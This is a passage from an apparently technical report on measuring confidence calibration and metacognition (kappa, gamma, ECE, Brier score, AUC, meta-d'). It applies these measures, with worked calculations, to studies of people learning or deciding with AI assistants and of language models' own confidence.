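Kappa is 1 when the student classifies every answer correctly and 0 when they do only as well as chance. It is also 0 for someone who says yes to everything, whatever their score, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement. It is −1 for the person who got 4 of 8 right and said yes only to the four wrong answers.

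In the always group, 50.3% of answers were right and students judged 66.3% to be right. Chance agreement is therefore 0.503 × 0.663 + 0.497 × 0.337, or about 0.50. Observed agreement was 5.17 ÷ 8, or about 0.65, so kappa is about 0.29. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.40 for the timed group and 0.32 for the never group. All three kappas are this report's own calculations from group averages.

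When agreement is corrected for chance, the timed group still does best, but the never group is much closer to the always group than to the timed group. On the raw agreement count, the never group was closer to the timed group, at 0.11 below it and 0.67 above the always group.

Kappa also depends on the score, which can make comparisons misleading. In an example from Kowalska and colleagues, two vets agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' left eyes, or 88%. Because they passed nearly all the eyes, much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, and kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then changed the data so that the vets agreed on "yes" for 27 eyes and "no" for 26, instead of 52 and 1. Agreement was still 53 of 60, but kappa rose to 0.77. In their simulations, kappa was most stable when between 25% and 75% of cases belonged to one category. The share of right answers in the three student groups ranged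 from 50% to 66%, so this problem should be mild here, but it would be serious on a test where most people scored 95%.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat such low values as a fault of kappa. In one of their cases, two raters both say "yes" to 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other 10, with each rater saying "yes" to five of them. Agreement is 90%, but kappa is −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic instead, which is 0.895 in this case.

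For two doctors, that may be the better description, but for self-judgment kappa's result is more useful. Suppose the table belongs to a student who got 95 of 100 questions right, doubted 5 of the right answers and trusted all 5 wrong ones. Anyone who relied on the student's doubts to find mistakes would have found none. Agreement is high only because the student said yes to almost every answer and almost every answer was right.

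*Gamma* is a common alternative, which Smith and Was define as (ad − bc) ÷ (ad + bc). It also runs from −1 to 1, but it becomes unreliable when a cell is empty, as often happens on short tests. For example, suppose a student trusted all 5 of their right answers and 2 of their 3 wrong ones. They doubted no right answers, so c is 0 and gamma is 5 ÷ 5 = 1, a perfect score despite the two mistakes they missed.

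This would have been common in Rotter and colleagues' experiment. The never group doubted only 13 right answers in total, so at least 19 of its 32 students doubted none, and for each of them gamma would be either 1 or undefined. Calculated here from the group totals, gamma is 0.59 for always, 0.77 for timed and 0.74 for never, so the never group is again close to the timed group. Students who practised without AI thus appear to judge their answers about as well as the timed group on one standard measure, but hardly better than the always group on another.

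Calculating kappa from group totals also mixes the skill of telling right answers from wrong ones with the skill of judging how well one did overall. Suppose one student gets 7 of 8 right and says yes to everything, while another gets 1 of 8 right and says no to everything. Each has a kappa of 0, since neither separated any right answer from a wrong one. But their combined table has 7 right answers judged yes, 7 wrong answers judged no, and 1 answer in each of the other two cells. This gives a kappa of 0.75, because each student knew roughly how well they had done overall. The values of 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32 may partly reflect this knowledge too, but measuring how much would require the individual students' data.

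### Whether timed access recalibrated students

Rotter and colleagues conclude that giving students AI access at the right moments "recalibrates" their view of their own performance, so that they judge it about as accurately as students who never used AI. The timed group had a significantly higher agreement count than the always group, and it had the highest kappa and the smallest signed error. After adjusting for the score, between 0.34 and 0.43 of its advantage in agreement remains.

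However, the timed group's signed error was smaller only because the group had fewer wrong answers to trust, so the smaller error is not evidence that timed access made students less inclined to overestimate. The timed group trusted the same share of wrong answers as the always group and doubted a smaller share of right ones. Doubting an answer lowers the estimate, so if the timed group had scored as low as the always group and kept these rates, it would have overestimated by 1.59, more than the always group's 1.28 (calculated here).

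Calibration in the strict sense concerns how often an answer is right given what the person said about it. When students in the timed group said yes, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% in the always group and 73% in the never group. When they said no, the answer was in fact right 29% of the time, and this figure was the same in all three groups. So a yes from a student in the timed group was more reliable than one from a student in the always group, which is a real benefit to anyone relying on it. But with the always group's score, the timed group's 75% would have been about 64%. Most of the improvement came from knowing more of the answers. (These percentages were calculated here from the recovered totals.)

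Students with timed access learned more than students with constant access and were probably less likely to doubt their correct answers, but they were no better at noticing their mistakes. The evidence therefore falls short of showing that timed access recalibrated students' confidence. Matching the never group is also a modest result, since students in that group missed nearly two-thirds of their mistakes.

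It is also unclear how much the timing itself contributed. In the timed group, 43.2% of students never used the AI, either because the agent did not open access or because they chose not to. The group averaged 2.46 requests per student, compared with 11.25 in the always group. Using the AI less could have produced the same results, regardless of timing. Testing this would require another group with equally limited access at arbitrary times.

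Rotter and colleagues ran nine sessions and gave everyone in a session the same condition, so that students would finish at about the same time. This weakens every comparison in the experiment, because any difference between sessions, such as who signed up together or how the experimenter explained the task, could look like an effect of the AI. The groups differed significantly in their mix of men and women, although the main results held when the researchers controlled for this.

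Their t-tests treat the students as independent. If as little as 3% of the variation in agreement counts lay between sessions, the difference between the timed and always groups would no longer be significant. For the difference in scores, the threshold is about 5%. Both thresholds were calculated for this report with the standard correction for grouped data, assuming sessions of equal size, but the largest session had 21 students, more than half the size of any of the three groups.

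## Graded confidence: calibration curves, squared error and absolute error

Someone who is 65% sure of an answer and someone who is 99% sure will both say yes when asked whether it is right. Ratings from 0 to 100% record this difference, and they let a researcher check whether answers rated 65% are right 65% of the time.

### Building a calibration curve

Take the person from the opening case again, who got 13 of 20 answers right, and suppose they gave only three different ratings.

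| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% | +20 points |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 50% | +40 points |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 50% | −10 points |

To draw a *calibration curve*, a researcher groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each group against that confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. This person is overconfident at 90% and 100% and slightly underconfident at 40%.

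This person's average confidence is (10 × 100 + 6 × 90 + 4 × 40) ÷ 20 = 85%, and 65% of their answers are right, so the bias is +20 percentage points, or +0.20.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) ignores the direction of each gap and weights it by the number of answers in the group:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.24. The bias is smaller because the underconfidence at 40% offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

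### How bins and short tests distort the error

People with a slider rarely give the same rating twice, so researchers usually sort ratings into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat each bin as a group. The ECE depends on which bins they choose. Suppose a person rates 20 answers at 55% and gets 15 right, then rates another 20 at 75% and gets 11 right. If the two groups are in separate bins, each is off by 20 points, so the ECE is 0.20. But if one bin covers 50% to 80%, the average confidence is 65% and 26 of the 40 answers (65%) are right, so the ECE is zero.

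Wide bins hide errors that cancel out, and narrow bins contain so few answers that luck looks like miscalibration. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes this trade-off. It proves that without sampling noise, binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it. It also shows that spreading the same number of answers over more bins makes real miscalibration harder to detect.

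ECE is noisy on short tests. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person answers 20 questions, giving five answers each a confidence rating of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The 70% group is certain to show a gap, because five answers can be 60% or 80% right but not 70%. This person's ECE would average about 0.15, and with 200 questions it would still average about 0.05 (both calculated here from the binomial distribution). An ECE of 0.15 from 20 questions is therefore no evidence that someone is miscalibrated.

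Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem in machine learning. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, using 200 samples and 15 bins of equal width, and the ECE was consistently well above zero. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less distorted results than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes the false error to fitting the calibration curve and measuring the gaps on the same data, so its method measures the gaps on data held back from the fitting.

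### Why the absolute gap for single answers misleads

If every answer has its own bin, the share of right answers in each bin is either 0% or 100%. ECE is then the average of |confidence − outcome|, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some researchers use this average to measure miscalibration, but it penalises people for being well calibrated.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the person honestly says 70%, the gap is 0.30 when the answer is right and 0.70 when it is wrong. The expected gap is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42. If they say 100%, the gap is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so exaggerating lowers the expected gap to 0.30 and makes them look more accurate.

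This happens at any probability other than 50%. If the true chance is p and the stated confidence is c, the formula is:

expected absolute gap = p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × c = p + c × (1 − 2p)

When p is above one half, 1 − 2p is negative, so the expected gap shrinks as c rises to 100%. When p is below one half, the best strategy is to say 0%.

The fault also appears in the 20-answer example. If the person learned from the calibration curve, they would replace their ratings of 100%, 90% and 40% with the shares of those answers that were right, which were 80%, 50% and 50%. Their ECE would fall from 0.24 to 0, but their average absolute gap would rise from 0.35 to 0.41.

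This problem affects the absolute error of an estimated total much less, because someone who estimates 14 correct answers out of 20 can actually score 14, while a single answer given 70% confidence can only be right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) also avoids most of the problem when each bin holds a reasonable number of answers, because it averages the outcomes in a bin before taking the absolute value.

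### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* squares the gap for each answer before averaging:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. For the answer with a 70% chance of being right, squaring reverses the ranking.

| | Says 70% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute gap | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The expected Brier score equals p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The rating c does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when c = p, so an honest rating always gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call such a score *proper*. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

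Even a small exaggeration can worsen expected squared error while improving expected absolute error. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance but announces 65%. This raises their expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.2425 and lowers their expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47. *Properization* (2018) likewise classifies mean absolute error as improper for yes-or-no events.

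Researchers can also pay people in a way that rewards honest ratings, as Fleming and colleagues did in their dot experiment. After each choice, the computer drew a number from 1 to 100. If the participant's confidence was higher than that number, they won a point for a correct choice and lost one for an error. Otherwise they entered a lottery, with the drawn number as their percentage chance of winning the point. Someone with a 70% chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.49 points by saying 70% and 0.40 by saying 100% (calculated here from the published formula).

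In the 20-answer example, the squared gaps add up to 5.5, so the Brier score is 5.5 ÷ 20 = 0.275. Someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25 whatever happened, so this person's ratings did worse than ratings with no information in them. Splitting the score shows why:

Brier score = base rate + calibration − discrimination

- The base-rate part is the share right times the share wrong, 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. It depends only on the person's score.
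- The calibration part is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table, 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.3 × 0.40² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.070. Lower is better.
- The discrimination part measures how far the share right in each group lies from the overall share of 65%. Every group is 15 points away, so it is 0.15² = 0.0225. Higher is better, which is why the formula subtracts it.

The total score is 0.2275 + 0.070 − 0.0225 = 0.275. This split is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same rating. The person's poor calibration worsened their score more than their discrimination improved it. With ratings of 80%, 50% and 50%, the calibration part would be zero and the score would be 0.205.

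The base-rate part of the Brier score depends on the share of answers that are right, so an AI that raises this share from 65% to 90% lowers the base-rate part from 0.2275 to 0.09. People's Brier scores can therefore improve even if they judge their answers no better than before.

Short tests distort the other two parts. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives how large the calibration part will be on average for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With K bins and n answers, it is:

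K ÷ (6n) × [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

With ten bins, this gives 0.073 for 20 answers and 0.008 for 200. The first value is slightly higher than the overconfident person's 0.070 above, although that person used only three levels.

Discrimination can also arise by chance, because small groups of answers will differ in the share that are correct even when confidence carries no information. Fleming and colleagues therefore used an adjusted index that divides discrimination by the base-rate part and corrects for the number of confidence levels. For the 20-answer example, the index is −0.001 (calculated here), so the apparent discrimination of 0.0225 is almost exactly what three arbitrary groups would produce by chance.

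### When a slider is not a probability scale

All these measures treat a rating of 70 as a claim that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. That is reasonable if the question asks for a probability, but many studies use a slider from "unsure" to "certain". A person guessing between two options might set such a slider to 0 to mean that they have no idea. Their chance of being right is 50%, so a researcher who reads the slider as a probability will record 50 points of underconfidence, even though the person knew they were guessing.

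If people use the whole slider to cover the range from guessing to certainty, a setting of 40 means 70% confidence on a two-option question and 55% on a four-option question. Fleming and colleagues avoided this problem by offering ratings only from 50% to 100% for a choice between two circles.

Verbal labels add another problem, because people attach different numbers to the same words, as decades of research cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) show. Bias, ECE and the Brier score need probabilities, but a five-point scale, such as the one in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), has no natural conversion to percentages. Its ratings can still show whether people were more confident when they were right, because that requires only that the ratings be ordered. In that study, people were more confident when they were right, both about the language model's response and about their own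 final answer.

### Belief in a language model's answers

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants for probabilities. Their study, first released as a preprint in 2024, later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). It compares a language model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read the model's explanations. In two experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. They saw either multiple-choice answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, or short trivia answers by a small version of GPT-4o. All three models are now outdated, so their own calibration is weak evidence about current systems.

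For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities. The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, they varied the length of the explanations and had the model write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

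The table gives the ECE for the models' own confidence and for people's confidence in the models. The last column covers only the cases in the second experiment where the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
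| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

With ordinary explanations, people were much worse calibrated than the two multiple-choice models, mainly because they were overconfident. GPT-4o and its readers had similar expected calibration error (ECE), but the model tended to be underconfident. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it misses this difference. A related measure that counts only overconfidence was 0.008 for GPT-4o and 0.084 for its readers.

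Steyvers and colleagues calculated expected calibration error (ECE) for whole groups because individuals gave too few ratings to calculate it for each person. Pooling reduces noise, but it lets one person's overconfidence cancel another's underconfidence at the same rating, so the figures don't describe a typical individual.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 85% right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected its usual 85% would have been 22 points overconfident. The same calculation gives 8 points for GPT-3.5 but only 1 for PaLM2, where people's calibration was worst, so question selection can't be the whole explanation.

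Matching the wording to the model's confidence also helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their AUC, the chance that they gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69, but it was still lower than the models' own AUC.

Wording strongly affected people's confidence in every version of the second experiment, with confidence lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure". People were also most confident after long explanations and least confident after the barest responses, which only named the answer and expressed a level of certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and its barest responses about 9. The extra text did not help people recognise errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the barest responses.

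The matched-wording results come from a simulation. Each participant saw wording that was unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the two matched. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which makes those results look better than they should. For GPT-3.5, ECE averaged 0.203 and AUC averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried. Both averages are worse than the best results but better than the results with ordinary explanations.

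The effect of wording may also depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question or look it up. They were more likely to rely on answers that expressed uncertainty in Japanese than in English. The study measured reliance, so it doesn't show whether people's confidence was calibrated in either language.

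Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the AI's answer, not in their own final answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, how the model's uncertainty was displayed changed people's confidence in their own answers but had little effect on their confidence in the model's.

### Authority labels and translation errors

In *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment*, Chen, Ren and Guo (2026) used both signed and absolute error to measure how well people judged their own decisions. In an experiment without AI, 180 Chinese university students reviewed translations from English, which the researchers attributed to a senior professional, an undergraduate or an unnamed translator. The researchers assigned these labels at random to the same 12 texts. Each text had six marked segments, three with errors and three without. Students decided whether to keep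 or revise each segment, then rated their confidence from 0 ("not confident at all") to 100 ("completely confident").

How overconfident the students were depends on how they read the confidence scale. They made the right decision 68.8% of the time and their average confidence was 75.3, which gives a bias of +6.5 points if the ratings are probabilities. If students used 0 to mean a coin toss, a rating of 75.3 would mean about 88%, and the bias would be about +19 points (calculated here).

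Chen and colleagues' absolute measure has the fault described above, because it averages the gap between confidence and a 0-or-1 outcome for each segment. The average gap was 0.287. With the same share of right decisions, a student who claimed 100% confidence every time would have scored 0.312, while one who correctly gave their success rate of 68.8% every time would have scored 0.43 (both scores calculated here).

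Even so, signed bias and absolute error gave similar results for the labels. On segments without errors, the undergraduate label raised signed bias by 0.058 and absolute error by 0.062, compared with no name. The professional label had little effect on those segments, but on segments with errors its effect was larger by 0.087 for signed bias and 0.094 for absolute error. All four results were highly significant.

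When the translator was unnamed, signed bias and absolute error lead to different conclusions about whether students were worse calibrated on segments with errors than on those without. Absolute error was significantly higher on segments with errors, by 0.035 (p = .038). Signed bias was 0.024 lower on those segments, but the difference was not significant (p = .182).

A little algebra explains both the agreement and the disagreement. Let W be the confidence students placed in wrong decisions and R the doubt they had about right ones, each averaged over all decisions. Signed bias is W − R and absolute error is W + R. The undergraduate label raised W by 0.060 and R by only 0.002, so both measures rose by about the same amount. On segments with errors, W was only 0.006 higher but R was 0.030 higher. Nearly all of the extra absolute error therefore came from doubt about decisions that turned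 out to be right. Such doubt may be entirely appropriate when the decision is hard, so this result is not good evidence of worse calibration. (These values were calculated here from the published estimates.)

Bias also rises when people make more mistakes but stay about as confident as before, so the signed results don't necessarily show inflated confidence, as Chen and colleagues interpret them. The undergraduate label raised the odds of revising a segment that needed no change by 75%. If students revised 25% of such segments when the translator was unnamed, they would have revised about 37% with the undergraduate label, lowering their accuracy by about 12 points. Bias rose by only about 6 points, so their confidence would have fallen by about 6. This calculation is rough because it applies the odds ratio to the group average, but confidence would have fallen for any starting rate between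 about 9% and 29%, the highest overall average that the published totals allow.

Chen and colleagues also report that calibration bias partly accounts for the labels' effect on how often students missed errors or made needless changes. But bias is confidence minus accuracy, and accuracy is 0 whenever a student makes either mistake. Bias is therefore calculated partly from the outcome it is meant to explain, so the two would be linked even if every student gave the same confidence rating every time.

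## Telling right answers from wrong ones

Ana and Ben each answer six questions and get three right. Their confidence ratings both average 70%, so both have a bias of +20 percentage points.

| | Ratings of right answers | Ratings of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90, 80, 70 | 80, 60, 40 |
| Ben | 80, 70, 60 | 80, 70, 60 |

Ana was usually less sure of her wrong answers. If she has time to recheck two answers, she will pick the two she rated lowest, at 40 and 60, and both are wrong. Ben gave his wrong answers the same ratings as his right ones, so his ratings don't help find his mistakes.

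### Computing AUC by hand

AUC puts a number on this difference. To calculate it, pair every right answer with every wrong one, which gives nine pairs here. A pair counts 1 if the right answer has the higher rating, 0.5 if the ratings tie, and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher rating. For Ana's three right answers:

- 90 is higher than 80, 60 and 40, which gives 3.
- 80 ties with 80 and is higher than 60 and 40, which gives 2.5.
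- 70 is lower than 80 but higher than 60 and 40, which gives 2.

Ana's pairs add up to 7.5 out of 9, so her AUC is 0.83. Ben's add up to 4.5, so his AUC is 0.5, which is what guessing would give.

The letters stand for "area under the curve". To draw the curve, a researcher picks a cut-off, such as 80, and finds what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers are rated at or above it. For Ana, these are two-thirds and one-third. The curve plots one share against the other for every possible cut-off, and the area under it is again 0.83.

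Yes-or-no judgments allow only one cut-off, so AUC equals 0.5 plus half the gap between the share of right answers a person trusts and the share of wrong answers they trust. The gap of 37 percentage points in Rotter and colleagues' timed group corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69 (our calculation).

If Ana adds 10 points to every rating, her average confidence rises to 80% and her bias to +30 points. Her AUC stays at 0.83, because the order of her ratings hasn't changed. If she adds 20 points instead, her 90 and both her 80s become 100, the top of the scale. A right answer that used to rank above a wrong one now ties with it, so her AUC falls to 0.78.

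AUC uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't measure how far apart they are. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This person has a perfect AUC despite being extremely overconfident.

### Gamma

The *Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation* uses the same pairs but leaves out the ties:

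gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (pairs in the right order + pairs in the wrong order)

Ana has 7 pairs in the right order, 1 in the wrong order and 1 tie, so her gamma is (7 − 1) ÷ (7 + 1) = 0.75. Ben has 3 pairs in each order, so his gamma is 0. For yes-or-no judgments, this calculation gives the same result as the earlier formula, (ad − bc) ÷ (ad + bc).

Leaving out ties makes gamma depend on how readily people give high ratings. Suppose Ana can say only "sure" or "unsure". If she says "sure" only when her confidence is at least 90, she is sure of one right answer and no wrong ones, and her gamma is 1. If she says it when her confidence is at least 80, she is sure of two right answers and one wrong one, and her gamma is 0.6. Her AUC is 0.67 in both cases. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers can mistake a difference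 in how readily people give high ratings for a difference in their ability to judge their answers.

### From d' to meta-d'

Both AUC and gamma tend to be higher when people are better at the task itself. Maniscalco and Lau developed *meta-d'* to deal with this. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people choose between two options when their evidence is noisy.

Suppose people look at photographs and say whether each face is real or synthetic. The theory treats a person's impression of how artificial a face looks as a single number. Synthetic faces produce higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary, so some real faces look more artificial than some synthetic ones. In the standard version, the numbers for each kind of face follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called *d'*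 (pronounced "d-prime") and measures how well the person's impressions separate synthetic faces from real ones.

The person sets a cut-off and says "synthetic" whenever the number is above it. The share of synthetic faces they call synthetic is the hit rate, and the share of real faces they call synthetic is the false-alarm rate. These two rates are enough to work out d':

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

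The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.84) is about 1, because about 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its peak. Similarly, z(0.16) is about −1, so someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Another person might have equally good evidence but say "synthetic" more readily, with a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. They classify only 81% of faces correctly, compared with the first person's 84%, but their d' is still 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.

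People can base their confidence on the same number. The further an impression is from the cut-off, the more confidence it justifies. The theory can therefore predict the AUC of an ideal observer, someone who uses all the evidence behind their choice when they rate their confidence. The table gives this AUC for three values of d', calculated here for a person who favours neither answer.

| d' | Share of answers right | AUC of an ideal observer |
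|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers judge their own answers as well as their evidence allows. Their AUCs differ only because some of them have better evidence.

To find meta-d', researchers work backwards from the confidence ratings. They ask what d' an ideal observer would need in order to produce those ratings. Suppose someone has a d' of 2, but their AUC is only 0.66. An ideal observer could reach that AUC with a d' of 1, so this person's meta-d' is about 1. (In practice, software fits the whole pattern of ratings, not just the AUC.) Dividing by the person's actual d' gives a measure of efficiency:

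efficiency ratio = meta-d' ÷ d' = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

A ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence separated right from wrong answers as well as the evidence allowed. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that the person lost 30% of the evidence between making a choice and rating their confidence in it.

AUC and the ratio can lead to opposite conclusions. Servajean and Servajean had three language models classify sentences and rate their own confidence, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. Mistral's model had a higher ratio when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing than DeepSeek's model had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative. But Mistral's model had a lower AUC because its d' was lower. Across all models and tasks, AUC was closely correlated with d' (rank correlation 0.9).

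### How scores and response habits affect the measures

Fleming and Lau considered AUC free of confidence bias but dependent on task performance, and recommended meta-d' and its ratio to d'. *The future of metacognition research* describes AUC the same way. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested this on data from existing experiments in which people made two-choice judgments about what they saw. Rahnev compared easier with harder conditions, and recoded the confidence ratings to imitate people who give higher or lower ratings. The table shows how much each measure changed, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), averaged over three datasets.

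| Measure | Easier task | Higher confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| Gamma | +2.95 | −0.61 |
| Meta-d' | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| Meta-d' ÷ d' | −0.18 | +0.27 |

An easier task greatly raised AUC, gamma and meta-d' and slightly lowered the ratio. Higher ratings affected all four measures. AUC doesn't change if the order of the ratings stays the same, as when Ana added 10 points, but people who favour one end of a scale often give the same rating to answers they would otherwise have told apart. Rahnev found no clear effect of favouring one of the two answers, but the experiment he used to test this had only ten participants.

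The ratio becomes unstable when d' is close to zero, because it divides by d', so Rahnev advises using tasks with a d' above 1 (about 69% correct). Mixing easy and hard questions can inflate the ratio. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that it also depends on response caution, or how much evidence people gather before they answer. Rahnev still considers the ratio a good default, but recommends using several measures and warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means evidence was lost.

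All these measures need many answers per person. Rahnev calculated them separately from each half of a person's answers. Across people, the two results agreed well with samples of 100 answers (an average correlation of 0.86) but poorly with samples of 50 (0.42). He recommends at least 100 answers per person, or 400 for studies of differences between individuals, but most tests of people working with a chatbot are far shorter.

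### When part of the answer comes from a machine

For someone working alone, d' measures the evidence behind the person's own choice. When they work with an AI, they may not see some of that evidence. Suppose someone copies every answer from an AI that has a d' of 2, and can't tell which answers are wrong. The joint answers also have a d' of 2, but the person's meta-d' is 0, so the ratio of meta-d' to d' is 0. This person saw only the AI's answers and not the evidence behind them, so the usual reading of the ratio, that they wasted all of that evidence, is wrong.

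If the AI also displays its confidence and the person copies that too, the ratio rises to the AI's own ratio, even though the person understands the answers no better. People do seem to copy some of the AI's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in a decision was closer to the AI's after they considered its advice, especially when they ended up agreeing with it. A high AUC for joint answers may therefore partly reflect how well the AI's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones.

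The ratio can also exceed 1. If people choose an answer alone, then see the AI's answer before rating their confidence in their own, they have evidence for the rating that they did not have for the choice. Servajean and Servajean note that such extra information can raise discrimination above the supposed optimum.

Chatbot studies often use questions that don't fit the theory. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* points out that the ratio assumes only two possible stimuli, such as dots moving left or right, and proposes a model that allows for varying difficulty. A law-school admission test has many different questions, and some may be harder for the AI than others. Researchers can relabel every answer as correct or incorrect and calculate the ratio from those labels, but Servajean and Servajean warn that this may break the theory's assumptions.

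Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, applied signal detection theory to people receiving advice. They had 295 people classify 80 faces as real or synthetic and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each face came with guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from humans and was wrong half the time. Average d' was 0.87 with AI guidance and 0.94 with human guidance, while meta-d' was only 0.13 and 0.09. The ratios of meta-d' to d' are therefore about 0.15 and 0.10 (calculated here).

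Pearson and colleagues' d' measures how well people told good guidance from bad, which is related to telling real faces from synthetic ones but isn't the same. It therefore doesn't show that people used only 10% or 15% of their evidence. The study counted a hit when someone classified a face correctly after correct guidance, and a false alarm when someone classified a face incorrectly after incorrect guidance. In both cases, the person followed the guidance. The published averages confirm this definition, since people followed correct guidance for 30.3 of 40 faces and incorrect guidance for 17.3 of 40, which gives a d' of 0.87 (calculated here), close to the reported overall average of 0.90.

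The same definition affects their measure of response bias. With these hits and false alarms, it measures a tendency to follow the guidance, although they interpret it as a tendency to say "real". The ratio would have its usual meaning only if d' and meta-d' described the same choice and used the same hits and false alarms.

The AI's own discrimination is easier to interpret, and it can matter more than its accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, then revise their answer after seeing an AI's answer and confidence. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but had AUCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. People's final accuracy with them was 67%, 69%, 73% and 78%. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99, and people who used it also reached 78% because they could rely on their own judgment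 when its confidence was low.

### Fraction practice with and without an assistant

Maier and colleagues measured both signed error and AUC in their fractions experiment. The 704 participants, all adults in the UK, saw the correct solution after each of ten practice problems. One group practised without AI, and the other four had a chat assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request.

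One of these four groups had only the assistant. After each problem, a second group also received *metacognitive feedback*, a short AI-written note about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. For each correct answer, a third group earned a reward of 10 points if they had asked for no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The fourth group received both the feedback and the reward.

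After predicting their scores, participants took the six-question test without AI and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table gives signed error as estimate minus score, so its signs are the opposite of the published ones.

| Group | People | Average score (of 6) | Signed error | Average AUC | People without an AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | 3.9 | −0.93 | 0.75 | 64 |
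| AI only | 137 | 3.7 | −0.53 | 0.70 | 63 |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 4.0 | −0.60 | 0.75 | 64 |
| AI and reward | 138 | 3.5 | −0.68 | 0.76 | 48 |
| AI, feedback and reward | 139 | 3.8 | −0.55 | 0.72 | 64 |

Having the assistant did not significantly lower test scores compared with practising alone (p = .244). Feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, p = .026) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (odds ratio 1.51, p = .030). Both feedback results come from one-sided tests, and their two-sided 95% confidence intervals just reach or include an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect. The reward had no significant effect on either outcome.

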